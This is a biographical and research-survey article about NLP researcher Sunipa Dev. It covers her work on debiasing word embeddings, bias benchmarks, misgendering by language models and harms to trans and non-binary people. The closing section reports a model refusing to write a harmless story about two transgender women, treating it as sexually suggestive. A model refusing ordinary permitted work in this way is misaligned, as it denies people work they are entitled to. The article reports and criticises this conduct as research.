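# Sunipa Dev: research career from word embeddings at Utah to Google Research

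## Career, community roles and basic concepts

Sunipa Dev is a computer scientist at Google Research who works in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate or produce human language. She studies how such systems carry social bias and how well they serve people outside the West. She received her doctorate from the University of Utah in 2020, became a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in January 2021, and then joined Google. At Utah she worked on measuring and removing bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. At UCLA she studied how language technology harms non-binary people and whether bias tests can be trusted. At Google she has mostly worked with people in many countries to build datasets of stereotypes.

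### From Utah to Google

Dev did her doctoral work in Utah's School of Computing under Jeff Phillips. In her dissertation, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (Dev, 2020), she thanks Phillips for teaching her how to ask the right questions as well as how to answer them. Vivek Srikumar, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Kai-Wei Chang and Yan Zheng also sat on the committee that approved the dissertation in October 2020. Srikumar was also her co-author, and Dev credits Venkatasubramanian with her broader view of responsible AI. Zheng had been her mentor at Visa Research, the payment company's laboratory. Dev also thanks collaborators at Microsoft, so she had worked with industrial researchers before she joined Google.

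Dev thanks Chang, who was on her committee, for helping to open up opportunities for "future work", and within a few months she was working with him at UCLA, where he was then an assistant professor. She held a Computing Innovation Fellowship, a postdoctoral award with money from the US National Science Foundation. The Computing Research Association (CRA) dates the start of the fellowship to January 2021 in a profile of its fellows from that year. Her project at the time was to identify, measure and reduce stereotypes in language representations, and to make language processing more inclusive of non-binary people. That same year she co-presented a tutorial at AAAI, a large general AI conference, using an interactive visual tool to show how language representations carry social bias and what can reduce it. She was also organising a workshop on responsible AI at KDD, the main data mining conference.

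Dev moved to Google between September 2021 and June 2022, though the earlier date is less certain. A paper version from September 2021 lists her affiliation as UCLA, but researchers often sign a paper with the affiliation under which they did the work. *Reducing gender-based harms in AI with Sunipa Dev* (Catahan, 2022), an interview published on Google's company blog on 29 June 2022, introduced her as a Google research scientist. She had probably joined some time before the interview, because she was already describing ongoing work with social scientists and non-governmental organisations in India.

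Dev's team at Google appears under at least three names, and it is unclear whether she changed teams or Google renamed and regrouped them. In the June 2022 interview, Dev said she was on the "Responsible AI - Human Centered Technology team". Google Research's undated staff profile, *Sunipa Dev*, lists her as a research scientist on the Ethical AI team who audits large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) for fairness, interpretability, transparency and inclusivity. Her later title is senior research scientist, so the profile most likely describes her first years at the company, though it is unclear whether it comes before or after the interview. On her own website, where the newest entries date from 2025, Dev describes herself as a senior research scientist and tech lead in Future of AI and Society, within Google Research.

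The latest dated evidence of Dev's post is from March 2026, when *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran et al., 2026) listed Google Research as the affiliation for her and all her co-authors. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, her co-first author on that paper, is her most frequent collaborator at the company.

### Workshops, ethics review and teaching

Dev does much of her work for other researchers through the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. Its conferences host small workshops on single themes, whose organisers gather papers, arrange reviews and edit the proceedings. Her author page in the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive, lists her as an editor of all four editions of the workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP, from 2023 to 2026. Only Dev, Prabhakaran and Luciana Benotti, of the National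 University of Córdoba in Argentina, have edited every edition. Dev thinks the workshop has helped to mobilise researchers who work on languages and cultures worldwide.

She also co-edited the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of a workshop on NLP and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. A third workshop, Widening NLP, supports researchers from groups underrepresented in the field. Dev helped to edit its 2023 proceedings. She now calls herself an adviser and former organiser, and the 2024 list of organisers no longer includes her.

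Her most administrative role was as one of three ethics chairs of the 2024 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, held in Miami. The front matter of the proceedings lists her with Benotti and Snigdha Chaturvedi of the University of North Carolina (EMNLP, 2024). When a reviewer or editor flags a paper as possibly harmful, ethics chairs read the reason, decide whether the paper needs an ethics review, find someone to write it, and pass the advice on to the people who accept or reject papers. At EMNLP 2024 they shared this work with the ethics chairs of ACL Rolling Review, the common review system for the society's conferences.

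Much of the job is sorting flagged papers. According to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, reviewers and editors flagged 369 papers at EMNLP 2024, and 73 of them, about one in five, received an ethics review. The proportion was lower at the society's main conference that year, with 56 reviews for 391 flagged papers. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, explain why so many flags don't lead to a review. Most have an empty justification field or an entry such as "None". Many others are raised only because a paper has no ethics section, which is optional. They also warn against flagging a paper merely because it uses human labellers, handles a sensitive topic or deals with the ethics of NLP, as a good part of Dev's own work does.

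Dev reports on her website that the three EMNLP chairs drafted guidelines for future editions. No text under their names seems to be public. The closest public document is ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a compilation that includes a component by Prabhakaran and Malihe Alikhani, who credit an unnamed "EMNLP 2024 ethics chair" with helping them. At least one of the three therefore contributed to that component, but the compilation as a whole is not their work.

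Its practical advice to chairs is fairly detailed:

- Reserve two to three weeks for ethics review, and refuse requests that come in after the deadline.
- Give each flagged paper to one chair, who makes the first assessment and chases the reviewer.
- Expect about 4% of all submissions to need a full review, recruit for 5%, and give no reviewer more than two to four papers.
- Draw the committee from every continent, and send papers to reviewers in another country, since a reviewer's own institution or government may apply pressure.

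EMNLP 2024 recruited along similar lines. In its call for volunteer ethics reviewers EMNLP especially invited people from "diverse geographical locations and demographic identities".

The reviewers' task is clearer, because the EMNLP chairs pointed to ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*. A reviewer looks for a "substantial ethical issue", meaning a risk of harm beyond what the field currently accepts. For each issue, the reviewer has to name the part of the society's code of ethics that the work breaches and propose a remedy. National law is not a valid standard. In one example of a bad review, the reviewer criticises a paper because its labellers were paid less than £8.91 an hour, the British minimum wage at the time. A better reviewer would ask whether the labellers earned a living wage where they live.

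*Geo-Cultural Representation and Inclusion in Language Technologies* (Dev and Qadri, 2024) describes a tutorial for that year's LREC-COLING conference in Turin. Rida Qadri is a colleague at Google Research who studies the cultural assumptions built into generative AI. Participants were to do several kinds of labelling task and then look at how their backgrounds had shaped their judgements of what counts as an appropriate picture of a culture. Later in 2024 Dev was a keynote panellist at the first Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), where she spoke about the importance of multicultural AI. In March 2025 she was due to give another tutorial, on testing generative models across cultures, with Benotti, Prabhakaran and Guido Ivetta at the Khipu AI meeting in Santiago, Chile.

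Dev was named to MIT Technology Review's global Innovators Under 35 list for 2025. Its profile, *Sunipa Dev* (2025), describes her as working to make generative AI safer and more globally relevant. She has also been on the list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, received the DAAD AInet award while at UCLA, and shared an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL for work on the robustness of bias measurements.

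### Word embeddings and the angle between them

A language system has to turn words into numbers before it can compute with them. The crudest way is to assign each word its own position in a long list, with a one in that position and zeros everywhere else. Dev points out in her dissertation that for most languages this list needs about 100,000 entries or more, nearly all of them zero. This method also makes every word equally different from every other.

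A word embedding is much shorter, typically a few hundred numbers, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear near each word in a large body of text. "Tea" and "coffee" both turn up near "cup", "drink" and "morning", so they end up with similar lists. An embedding is harder to interpret than the long list, in which each position belongs to one known word. The program spreads every concept over many positions, so nobody knows in advance what any single number stands for. Dev's early work therefore uses geometry, looking at directions and angles instead of individual numbers.

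Each list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To compute it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths. Suppose that "tea" is (3, 4) and "coffee" is (4, 3), in a toy embedding with two numbers per word. Both arrows have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, and so

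cos θ = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96,

which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, 0 that they stand at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Length drops out: doubling "tea" to (6, 8) leaves the result at 0.96. With 300 numbers per word the formula is the same.

Bias enters word embeddings the same way meaning does, through the words that appear together in the training text. If the text mostly mentions nurses alongside "she", the arrow for "nurse" will lie closer to "she" than to "he". The arrow for "queen" will too, but there the link is part of the word's meaning. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of association, and a good part of Dev's doctoral work concerns how to separate the prejudiced ones from those a reader would want to keep.

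### Stereotypes, harms and how researchers test for them

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group of people. In the datasets that Dev and others build, each stereotype is a pair of an identity and an attribute, such as "Germans" and "punctual". This format makes it easy for a program to combine thousands of pairs with a fixed set of sentences and check how a model responds, but it leaves out a lot. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Dev and colleagues, 2025) adds, among other things, the group that holds the belief and the context in which it comes up. A belief about Germans may be common in Italy but unknown in Kenya, for example.

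Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that a biased system can do. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, money or services unfairly, as when a program that ranks job applications marks women down. Representational harm occurs when a system misrepresents, misnames or omits a group, even if nobody loses a job or a loan. The recurring example in Dev's UCLA work is misgendering, which means referring to a person with a gendered term that does not match their gender identity. Dev told Catahan that such "small jabs" in a person's own emails and text messages can add up to larger psychological damage, and that they do more harm to people who already have to defend their identities elsewhere.

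Allocational harm is often the easier of the two to measure, at least where outcomes are recorded, because researchers can compare how many men and women the program shortlists. Whether a description demeans a group is a matter of judgement, so researchers rely on annotators, the people who label data. An annotator might see the pair "Germans, punctual" and say whether people where they live commonly hold that belief. Developers tend to treat the labels as ground truth when training and testing models. But Dev and Qadri note that it is unclear how far annotators draw on their own social and cultural identity when they answer. If they draw on it heavily, a dataset labelled in one country partly reflects that country's culture.

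Labelled items of this kind go into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark might have 1,000 questions and measure the share of answers in which a model relies on a stereotype. Because every model is tested on the same items, the scores can be compared, but only for what the items cover. A model could do well on a benchmark of American stereotypes and still repeat Indian ones.

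## University of Utah: measuring and removing bias in word embeddings

Dev's doctoral research examined how word embeddings represent concepts such as gender. No single number in a word's vector stands for a concept, so in her dissertation Dev looks for the directions along which words differ by gender, occupation or nationality. She asks whether she can separate one concept from another without damaging the rest of the embedding. Concepts overlap because there are far more of them than there are numbers in a vector, so their directions can't all be at right angles. A direction for race, for example, may partly align with one for good and bad.

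One chapter compares whole embeddings. Two programs that learn vectors for the same words may produce embeddings with similar shapes but different orientations, and Dev shows how to compute the rotation that best aligns them. This also helps with translation, because a rotation computed from a small set of known word pairs can match words across a much larger vocabulary.

### Finding a gender direction and projecting it out

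In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), Dev and Phillips trained GloVe, a standard program for learning word embeddings, on a copy of the English Wikipedia with about 4.57 billion words. They kept the 100,000 most frequent words.

To remove a bias, Dev and Phillips first needed to find its direction. The usual method is to take pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "he" and "she", subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the direction that best fits all the differences. They noticed that many of the most gendered words in their embedding were first names, so they also tried a looser method. They averaged the vectors of ten common male names, did the same for ten female names, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1. The cosine between this direction and the one from word pairs was 0.809, an angle of about 36 degrees. That is close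 in 300 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles.

The second step is linear projection, which takes away from every word w whatever part of it lies along the bias direction v:

w' = w − (w · v)v

Here w · v is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and it measures how far w extends along v. Suppose that v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and that "nurse" is (2, 1). Then

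w · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2,

w' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new vector has no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If "doctor" is (1, −2), the same steps turn it into (1.6, −1.2). The vectors for "nurse" and "doctor" were at right angles before and now point in the same direction. This example exaggerates the effect because removing one of two dimensions leaves only a line. A real embedding with 300 dimensions still has 299 in which the two words can differ.

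Projection changed the answers to analogies in the real embedding. To complete "man is to woman as doctor is to ...", a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "doctor", adds the vector for "woman" and finds the nearest word. The answer was "nurse" before projection and "physician" afterwards. For "he is to she as captain is to ...", the answer changed from "mrs" to "lieutenant".

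Names were most useful for biases that have no natural word pairs. Race and age have no equivalent of "he" and "she", but some names are more common in one group or generation than another. Dev and Phillips found words such as "drugs" and "illegal" close to the direction that separates Hispanic from European-American names. They measured the bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. Here the test compares how closely each group's names lie to pleasant and unpleasant words, and a score of 0 means no difference. Projection cut the score from 1.461 to 0.480 for Hispanic names and from 1.803 to 0.425 for African-American names. The score for age fell much less, from 0.915 to 0.704. They used half of the names to find each direction and the other half to test it, so the reductions don't come only from testing on the same names.

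### Comparison with hard debiasing

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) had introduced hard debiasing, the best-known method at the time. Kai-Wei Chang, who co-wrote the paper, later sat on Dev's committee. Hard debiasing also projects out a gender direction, but only for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". It leaves words like "queen" alone, because gender is part of their meaning. It then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both.

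All this depends on knowing which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues identified these words using dictionary definitions, crowd workers and a classifier that extended the list to the remaining vocabulary. Dev and Phillips dropped the lists and projected every word, including "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Schmidt with an earlier method that also removed gender from the whole embedding.

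Dev and Phillips reported that their simpler method, projection, worked better than hard debiasing, but how much better depends on the test. One of their own tests measures how often an analogy such as the one about doctors returns a synonym or plural of the same profession. The rate was 12.8% in the original embedding, 14.5% after hard debiasing and 28.3% after projection. On WEAT, using career and family words, the two methods were nearly equal, with the score falling from 1.623 to 1.221 after hard debiasing and to 1.233 after projection. Projection's clear lead on bias therefore comes from tests that Dev and Phillips designed. Projection also did better on a standard test of whether similar words have similar vectors, where the score fell from 0.637 to 0.627, compared with 0.537 after hard debiasing.

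They also tried removing bias from the text instead of the vectors, by randomly swapping gendered words such as "he" and "she" before training. This lowered the WEAT score more than any other method, but bias measured through first names such as "John" and "Mary", which the swaps left unchanged, got worse.

### The inference test

WEAT and the analogy tests measure angles between vectors. But most language systems feed the vectors into further layers of computation, where a small angle may matter a great deal or not at all. Angles are also hard to use with contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, so "driver" has no single vector to measure.

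In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019), Dev, Li and colleagues therefore tested what a system does with its vectors. They used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "The accountant ate a bagel" doesn't indicate the accountant's gender, so it should be neutral towards both "The man ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel". A model with GloVe vectors often got such cases wrong. Given "The driver owns a cabinet", its most likely label was entailment for "The man owns a cabinet" and contradiction for "The woman owns a cabinet".

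To test this, they filled a fixed sentence pattern with 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three gendered word pairs (man and woman, guy and girl, gentleman and lady). They left out occupations that specify a gender, such as "nun". This produced more than two million sentence pairs, all of which should be neutral. Their main score is the average probability that a model assigns to "neutral", which would be 1 for a model without bias.

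They then removed the he–she direction and reran the test. As a control, they also removed random directions to check whether any disturbance to the vectors would push the model towards "neutral".

| Embedding, and where they applied projection | Before | Gender direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| ELMo, all three layers | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
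| ELMo, first layer only | 0.417 | 0.488 | 0.414 |
| BERT, in testing only | 0.421 | 0.396 | 0.398 |
| BERT, in training and testing | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.338 |

Projection helped with GloVe, but not when it used random directions. Accuracy on ordinary inference questions rose slightly, from 86.98% to 87.20%. But the score of 0.480 was far from 1, and the model still chose a label other than "neutral" for nearly half of the pairs.

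Odd test sentences, such as one about a mechanic who can afford a pig, probably don't explain a score of 0.387 on their own. Dev and colleagues point out that the same models answer almost 90% of standard test questions correctly. GloVe also had a higher starting score, 0.713, on their nationality test, which used similar sentences to compare, for example, "The evil person crashed a car" with "The French person crashed a car". The comparison between the two tests is loose because their word lists differ. Some of the remaining bias may come from the data used to train the models to do inference, which contains stereotypes of its own.

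ELMo and BERT, the two contextual embeddings in the table, were harder to fix. Each begins with a layer that looks up a fixed vector for a word or piece of a word, without using context. Projection worked only when applied to that layer. With BERT, the researchers had to apply it both while training the model for inference and while testing it.

Even then, projection worked only for gender. In GloVe, it had raised the nationality score from 0.713 to 0.808 and the religion score from 0.710 to 0.794. In ELMo's first layer, it made both scores worse, with nationality falling from 0.698 to 0.624. Dev and colleagues suspected that the later layers might put the bias back from context, but did not establish this. They didn't try nationality or religion with BERT, because it splits a word like "Kosovar" into several pieces and they had no method for finding a direction from pieces.

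### Does the bias survive?

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) meanwhile argued that this kind of debiasing mostly hides bias. Researchers defined a word's bias as its component along the gender direction and then deleted that component, so they were almost guaranteed to succeed by their own measure. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were.

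To show this, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and had a program sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias with 92.5% accuracy after hard debiasing, compared with 99.9% before. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and had it predict the gender of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time after debiasing, down from 98.3%. They worried that a program screening job applications could learn to mark down one stereotypically female word and extend the penalty to similar words, even if the word "she" never appeared.

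They tested hard debiasing and a method called GN-GloVe, which gathers gender information into one number during training so that users can drop it. They did not test projecting all words, and the Utah group's answer relied on that gap. Dev and colleagues wrote that projection avoids the problem because it treats every word alike, whereas hard debiasing sorts words into categories and handles each category differently.

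This answer seems weak. For a neutral word such as "nurse", the two methods subtract the same component, apart from rescaling the vector. Gonen and Goldberg had removed "mother", "queen" and other gendered words from the vocabulary before clustering, so they mainly measured words that both methods treat alike. Projection would probably give much the same result. The inference test is better evidence for the Utah group because projection changed a model's behavior there, though it only partly reduced the bias. In their next paper, Dev and her co-authors cited Gonen and Goldberg for the point that removing a direction can leave bias behind.

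### Lost meaning and the OSCaR rotation

That paper was mainly about the opposite problem, that projection removes too much. In *OSCAR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) gave a GloVe-based model the sentences "A matriarch sold a watch" and "A woman sold a watch". The first entails the second, because a matriarch is by definition a woman. The model gave entailment a probability of 97% before projection but 16% afterwards, when "neutral" became the most likely label. Projection had erased part of the meaning of "matriarch" along with the stereotypes.

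Their alternative, OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification), deletes nothing. It takes two concepts that ought to be independent, here gender and occupation, and rotates one until the two stand at right angles. Imagine the two directions as arrows on a sheet of paper, 60 degrees apart. OSCaR holds one arrow still and turns the other by 30 degrees. Every other word casts a shadow on the sheet, and OSCaR turns that shadow too, by an amount that depends on where it falls:

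- A shadow along the fixed arrow doesn't move.
- A shadow halfway between the arrows, at 30 degrees, turns by 15 degrees.
- A shadow along the moving arrow turns by the full 30 degrees. Beyond it the turn gets smaller again, reaching zero directly opposite the fixed arrow.

OSCaR leaves the other 298 dimensions unchanged. It needs a short word list for each concept but not a list of words to protect, which nobody could complete for a whole language.

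To measure how much valid gender information each method removes, Dev and colleagues added inference questions whose answers depend on gender. "The lady bought a bagel" entails "The woman bought a bagel" and contradicts "The man bought a bagel". They used templates to produce about 47,000 pairs of each type. They also tested Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Gonen and Goldberg had developed with Shauli Ravfogel and others. INLP repeats the projection, here for 35 rounds, each time removing a new direction that still separates male from female words. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the correct label for GloVe. The starting point for neutral pairs is lower than in the earlier study, so the figures can be compared only with others in the table.

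| Method | Pairs that should be neutral | Pairs that should be entailment | Pairs that should be contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 89.5 | 84.0 |
| Linear projection | 38.2 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Hard debiasing | 34.7 | 66.8 | 54.4 |
| INLP | 49.9 | 74.8 | 62.4 |
| OSCaR | 40.0 | 84.5 | 74.7 |

OSCaR did better than linear projection in every column, but only by two to four points. INLP removed far more bias but also lost far more meaning. The best choice depends on the use. A system that works out whom "she" refers to needs the link between "matriarch" and "woman", while one that ranks job applicants can probably do without it.

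OSCaR's advantage over projection in reducing bias was larger with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. OSCaR raised the neutral score from 34.9 to 56.6, while projection raised it to 48.9. But projection caused hardly any of the loss of meaning that had prompted OSCaR. The entailment score was 94.9 before projection and 95.9 after it. Perhaps RoBERTa recovered the information from its other layers, or during further training, when its vectors could be adjusted. Either way, the argument for OSCaR in such models depends on how much bias it removes.

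All these experiments treat gender as male versus female. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that word embeddings represent other genders poorly or not at all, and leave measuring that problem to later research.

Dev also helped make the methods easier to inspect. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source web tool that breaks four debiasing methods into steps and shows how the words move at each one. Four of the nine authors worked at Visa Research, and the team tried the tool on embeddings of merchants as well as words. They noticed that different ways of finding a gender direction gave surprisingly different results, which matters because every method in this section starts from such a direction.

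### Findings from 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. GloVe dates from 2014, ELMo and BERT from 2018, and RoBERTa from 2019. Researchers still study static embeddings such as GloVe, partly because their geometry is simple enough to examine in full.

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed gender directions one after another from three static embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText. Removing the first direction reduced the average component of neutral words along the gender direction almost to zero, which is close to true by definition. But the associations that WEAT measures didn't line up with any one direction, and removing more directions sometimes raised the WEAT score. Each further removal also moved the vectors more, and words tended to lose more of their original neighbours. These results support Gonen and Goldberg's account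 of what projection leaves behind. They also support Dev's concern about lost meaning, at least for methods that remove many directions.

Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, tracked how a small LSTM, an older type of language model, represented gender during training. One dimension of its word vectors came to mark mainly female words, while information about male words was spread over the others. If that holds more widely, removing one direction may affect female and male stereotypes unequally. Van der Wal also compared the bias of 54 occupations in the vectors and in a sentence-similarity task. The correlation was 0.48 at the end of training, so bias in the vectors predicted bias in the task only moderately well.

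Current language models still begin by turning text into vectors, but developers now do much of their work on bias later, by training the finished model to give better answers. Van der Wal points out that this training can reduce biased output while the underlying associations remain, and that hostile prompts can still bring out the suppressed behaviour.

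## UCLA: harms to non-binary people and the reliability of bias tests

At Utah, Dev and her co-authors had decided for themselves which biases to look for, mostly stereotypes about men and women. At UCLA she began asking affected people what could go wrong. She told Catahan that her questions about harm had changed as language models evolved.

### The 2021 survey

Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed non-binary people who knew something about AI. Phillips and Chang were among the co-authors. The team recruited through social media and mailing lists, offered no payment and received 19 responses. Respondents tried out three tools:

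- Named entity recognition, which finds names in a text and labels them as people, organisations and so on.
- Coreference resolution, which works out which words refer to the same person or thing.
- Machine translation, for which they used Google Translate.

The survey asked respondents whether they could see or think of cases where each tool might have an undesirable outcome for non-binary people. Sixteen of the 19 (84.2%) said yes for each of the first two tools, and 17 (89.5%) said yes for translation. These figures don't measure how often such harms occur.

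The first tool failed to recognise the full name of a person whose first name was a single letter, as some chosen names are. Respondents worried that a hiring program might reject such a person's application for "not having a name". Given a text saying that Alice Smith plays for a soccer team and that "they" scored the most goals of any player, the second tool linked "they" to the team. Google Translate turned a French sentence about a woman marrying her wife into "she and his wife got married yesterday".

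Respondents most often ranked translation as the most harmful of the three. One feared that if a medical messaging system translated a patient's messages with male terms, nobody would ask about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.

All but two of the 19 respondents were white, and none was Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Twelve lived in the United States, and most of the others in Canada or Western Europe. Dev and colleagues write that this "severely limits the conclusions" they can draw. They present the survey as the first in a series, meant mainly to test its questions. They chose people familiar with AI so that respondents could suggest harms without leading examples, but acknowledge that this favoured people with more education and money. The study also covers only the English language and Western ideas of gender.

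### The cycle of erasure

Besides misgendering, the study is concerned with erasure, which means denying or obscuring non-binary identities. Dev and colleagues proposed that language technology can make erasure feed on itself:

1. Developers train models on text that rarely mentions non-binary people, or mentions them negatively, and the models reproduce this pattern.
2. People treat what the models produce as a source of truth.
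3. Writers absorb these ideas and stereotype non-binary characters or leave them out.
4. Their writing adds to the text from which later models learn.

The team measured only the first step. The English Wikipedia of March 2021 contained over 15 million uses of "he" and 4.8 million of "she", but only about 4,500 of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze". Some people use these neopronouns, or newer pronouns, instead of "he", "she" or "they". Most of the uses counted were unrelated to gender, since "Xe" was usually the name of an organisation and "ze" a Polish word. "They" was common but mostly plural.

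In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "her" and "woman", while those of "xe" were fragments such as "xa" and "gtx". The cosine between "doctor" and "woman" was 0.791, but between "doctor" and "nonbinary" it was 0.037. A test for job stereotypes would find little bias against non-binary people simply because GloVe had learned so little about the word "nonbinary". When the team used WEAT to compare binary and non-binary terms with pleasant and unpleasant words, the score was 0.916, but it was only 0.2 when they used pronouns alone. Vectors for such rare words are unstable, so neither score is very dependable.

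They also tried to extend the gender direction from the Utah work by looking for a main direction in a list of binary words, a list of non-binary pronouns, and both lists combined. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the combined direction was 1.48 for the binary direction and 1.93 for the non-binary one. They concluded that the combined direction mainly reflects binary gender.

This conclusion is doubtful. A distance of 1.93 means a cosine of −0.93, so the two directions are nearly opposite. But reversing a bias direction makes no difference, because projecting out v or −v removes the same component. If the team compared one direction per list, the non-binary direction was the closer match. The team also suggests that the combined direction captures how common the words are, and that explanation fits the figures better.

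The BERT experiment was closer to everyday misgendering. The team gave BERT sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment", each followed by a sentence with a blank for the pronoun, and repeated this with 919 names. BERT filled in "he" correctly 86.1% of the time, "she" 78.5% and "they" 52.1%. It never filled in "xe" or "ze" correctly, but neither word was in its vocabulary, so it had little chance of producing them.

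### MISGENDERED and newer models

Dev continued to study misgendering after moving to Google. In *MISGENDERED*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) gave models a statement of a person's pronouns, such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence with a pronoun missing. They combined 11 sets of pronouns, eight of them neopronouns, with 500 names and 50 sentence templates to produce 3.8 million test items. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, out of 11, as its answer, so a model could get "xe" right without having to produce the word unprompted.

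The models, including GPT-2, T5 and the first LLaMA, had at most about 7 billion parameters. Their average accuracy was 75.9% on "he" and "she". In the ACL Anthology version, they averaged 31.0% on "they" and 7.6% on neopronouns. The neopronoun result was no better than random guessing among the 11 options (about 9%), even though the answer was in the prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised neopronoun accuracy to 45.4%. A revised version has slightly higher averages and a best result of 64.7%.

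Hossain and colleagues attributed the failures partly to the scarcity of neopronouns in training text. In the collection used to train T5, masculine pronouns were 220 times as common as the "xe" set. The models handled non-binary pronouns best when the pronouns were paired with unisex names.

Those scores are now out of date. In July 2025, Tang, Ding and colleagues reran the test on five newer models for *Do They Understand Them?* (2025). Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored between 95.3% and 98.9% on each of the eight neopronouns, and Claude 4 Sonnet between 92.9% and 100%. DeepSeek-V3 scored as low as 1.2%, but it also scored only 21.0% on "he", so its low scores were probably due to the format of the task more than to the neopronouns. With examples, it scored at least 72.6% on every neopronoun.

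Language models repeat a person's stated pronoun more accurately when the text mentions no one else. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied passages in which a technician uses "they", a customer uses "she", and the model must then refer to the technician again. In earlier tests by their co-author Vagrant Gautam and others, adding one sentence about a second person had cut accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no mistakes. Accuracy was highest for "he", followed by "she", "they" and "xe".

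Trinley and colleagues looked for the cause inside ten open models by swapping parts of a model's internal state between two passages and checking whether its answer changed. They found three competing influences: the pronoun given for the technician, the most recent pronoun in the text, and the stereotype of the job. Together these accounted for at least 91% of the models' answers. They left out "xe" because models usually split the word into pieces. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

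For *MisgenderMender* (2024), Hossain, Dev and Singh surveyed gender-diverse people in the United States about automatic ways to deal with misgendering. They then collected 3,790 social media posts and model outputs about public figures whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth, and labelled each text for misgendering. A system given these texts has to detect misgendering and, where editing is appropriate, correct it.

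### Translation and the 2025 harm taxonomy

Dev's work on translation addressed only part of what the survey respondents had described. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024), which Dev co-authored, introduced a dataset for translation between English and 26 other languages. It contains passages whose grammar or wording makes a person's gender clear. For example, a system might wrongly translate a Bengali passage about an aunt as "I really like his jokes".

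In December 2023 they tested seven systems on translation into English. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 99.1%, but every system did worse when the right answer was "she" than when it was "he". GPT-4 had the highest overall score, but got only 66.7% in its weakest combination of language, gender and test set. The lowest such result for any system was 14.3%. Nearly all of these worst results are multiples of one seventh, so each probably comes from very few passages.

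The dataset leaves out non-binary pronouns and terms. Robinson and colleagues explain that covering them would require help from experts and communities, because languages and cultures differ so much in how they express non-binary gender. After reviewers objected, they replaced "misgendering" with "gender mistranslation", and they warn against using the dataset to measure the misgendering of non-binary people.

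Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, returned to asking people directly, and drew on the 2021 survey as a model. They surveyed 120 trans and non-binary people in the United States, more than six times as many as in 2021, and held five workshops with 20 experts from the community. Each workshop sorted harmful model behaviours into its own categories. The researchers merged the results into a taxonomy with five main types of harm:

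- Representational harms, such as stereotyping or erasure, which make up over half of the listed behaviours.
- Interpersonal harms, meaning risks to physical safety and mental wellbeing.
- Poorer service, for example when a model can't handle the way a community uses language.
- Harms to the wider social system, including misinformation.
- Allocational harms, such as reduced access to services.

Some of the harms come from safeguards. When the researchers asked a model for a story about two transgender women, it refused because it was not supposed to write anything sexually suggestive. Other harms come from a narrow focus. When asked for five plots about a transgender man called Alex, one model made all five about his identity. When the prompt left out the word "transgender", none of the plots focused on his identity.

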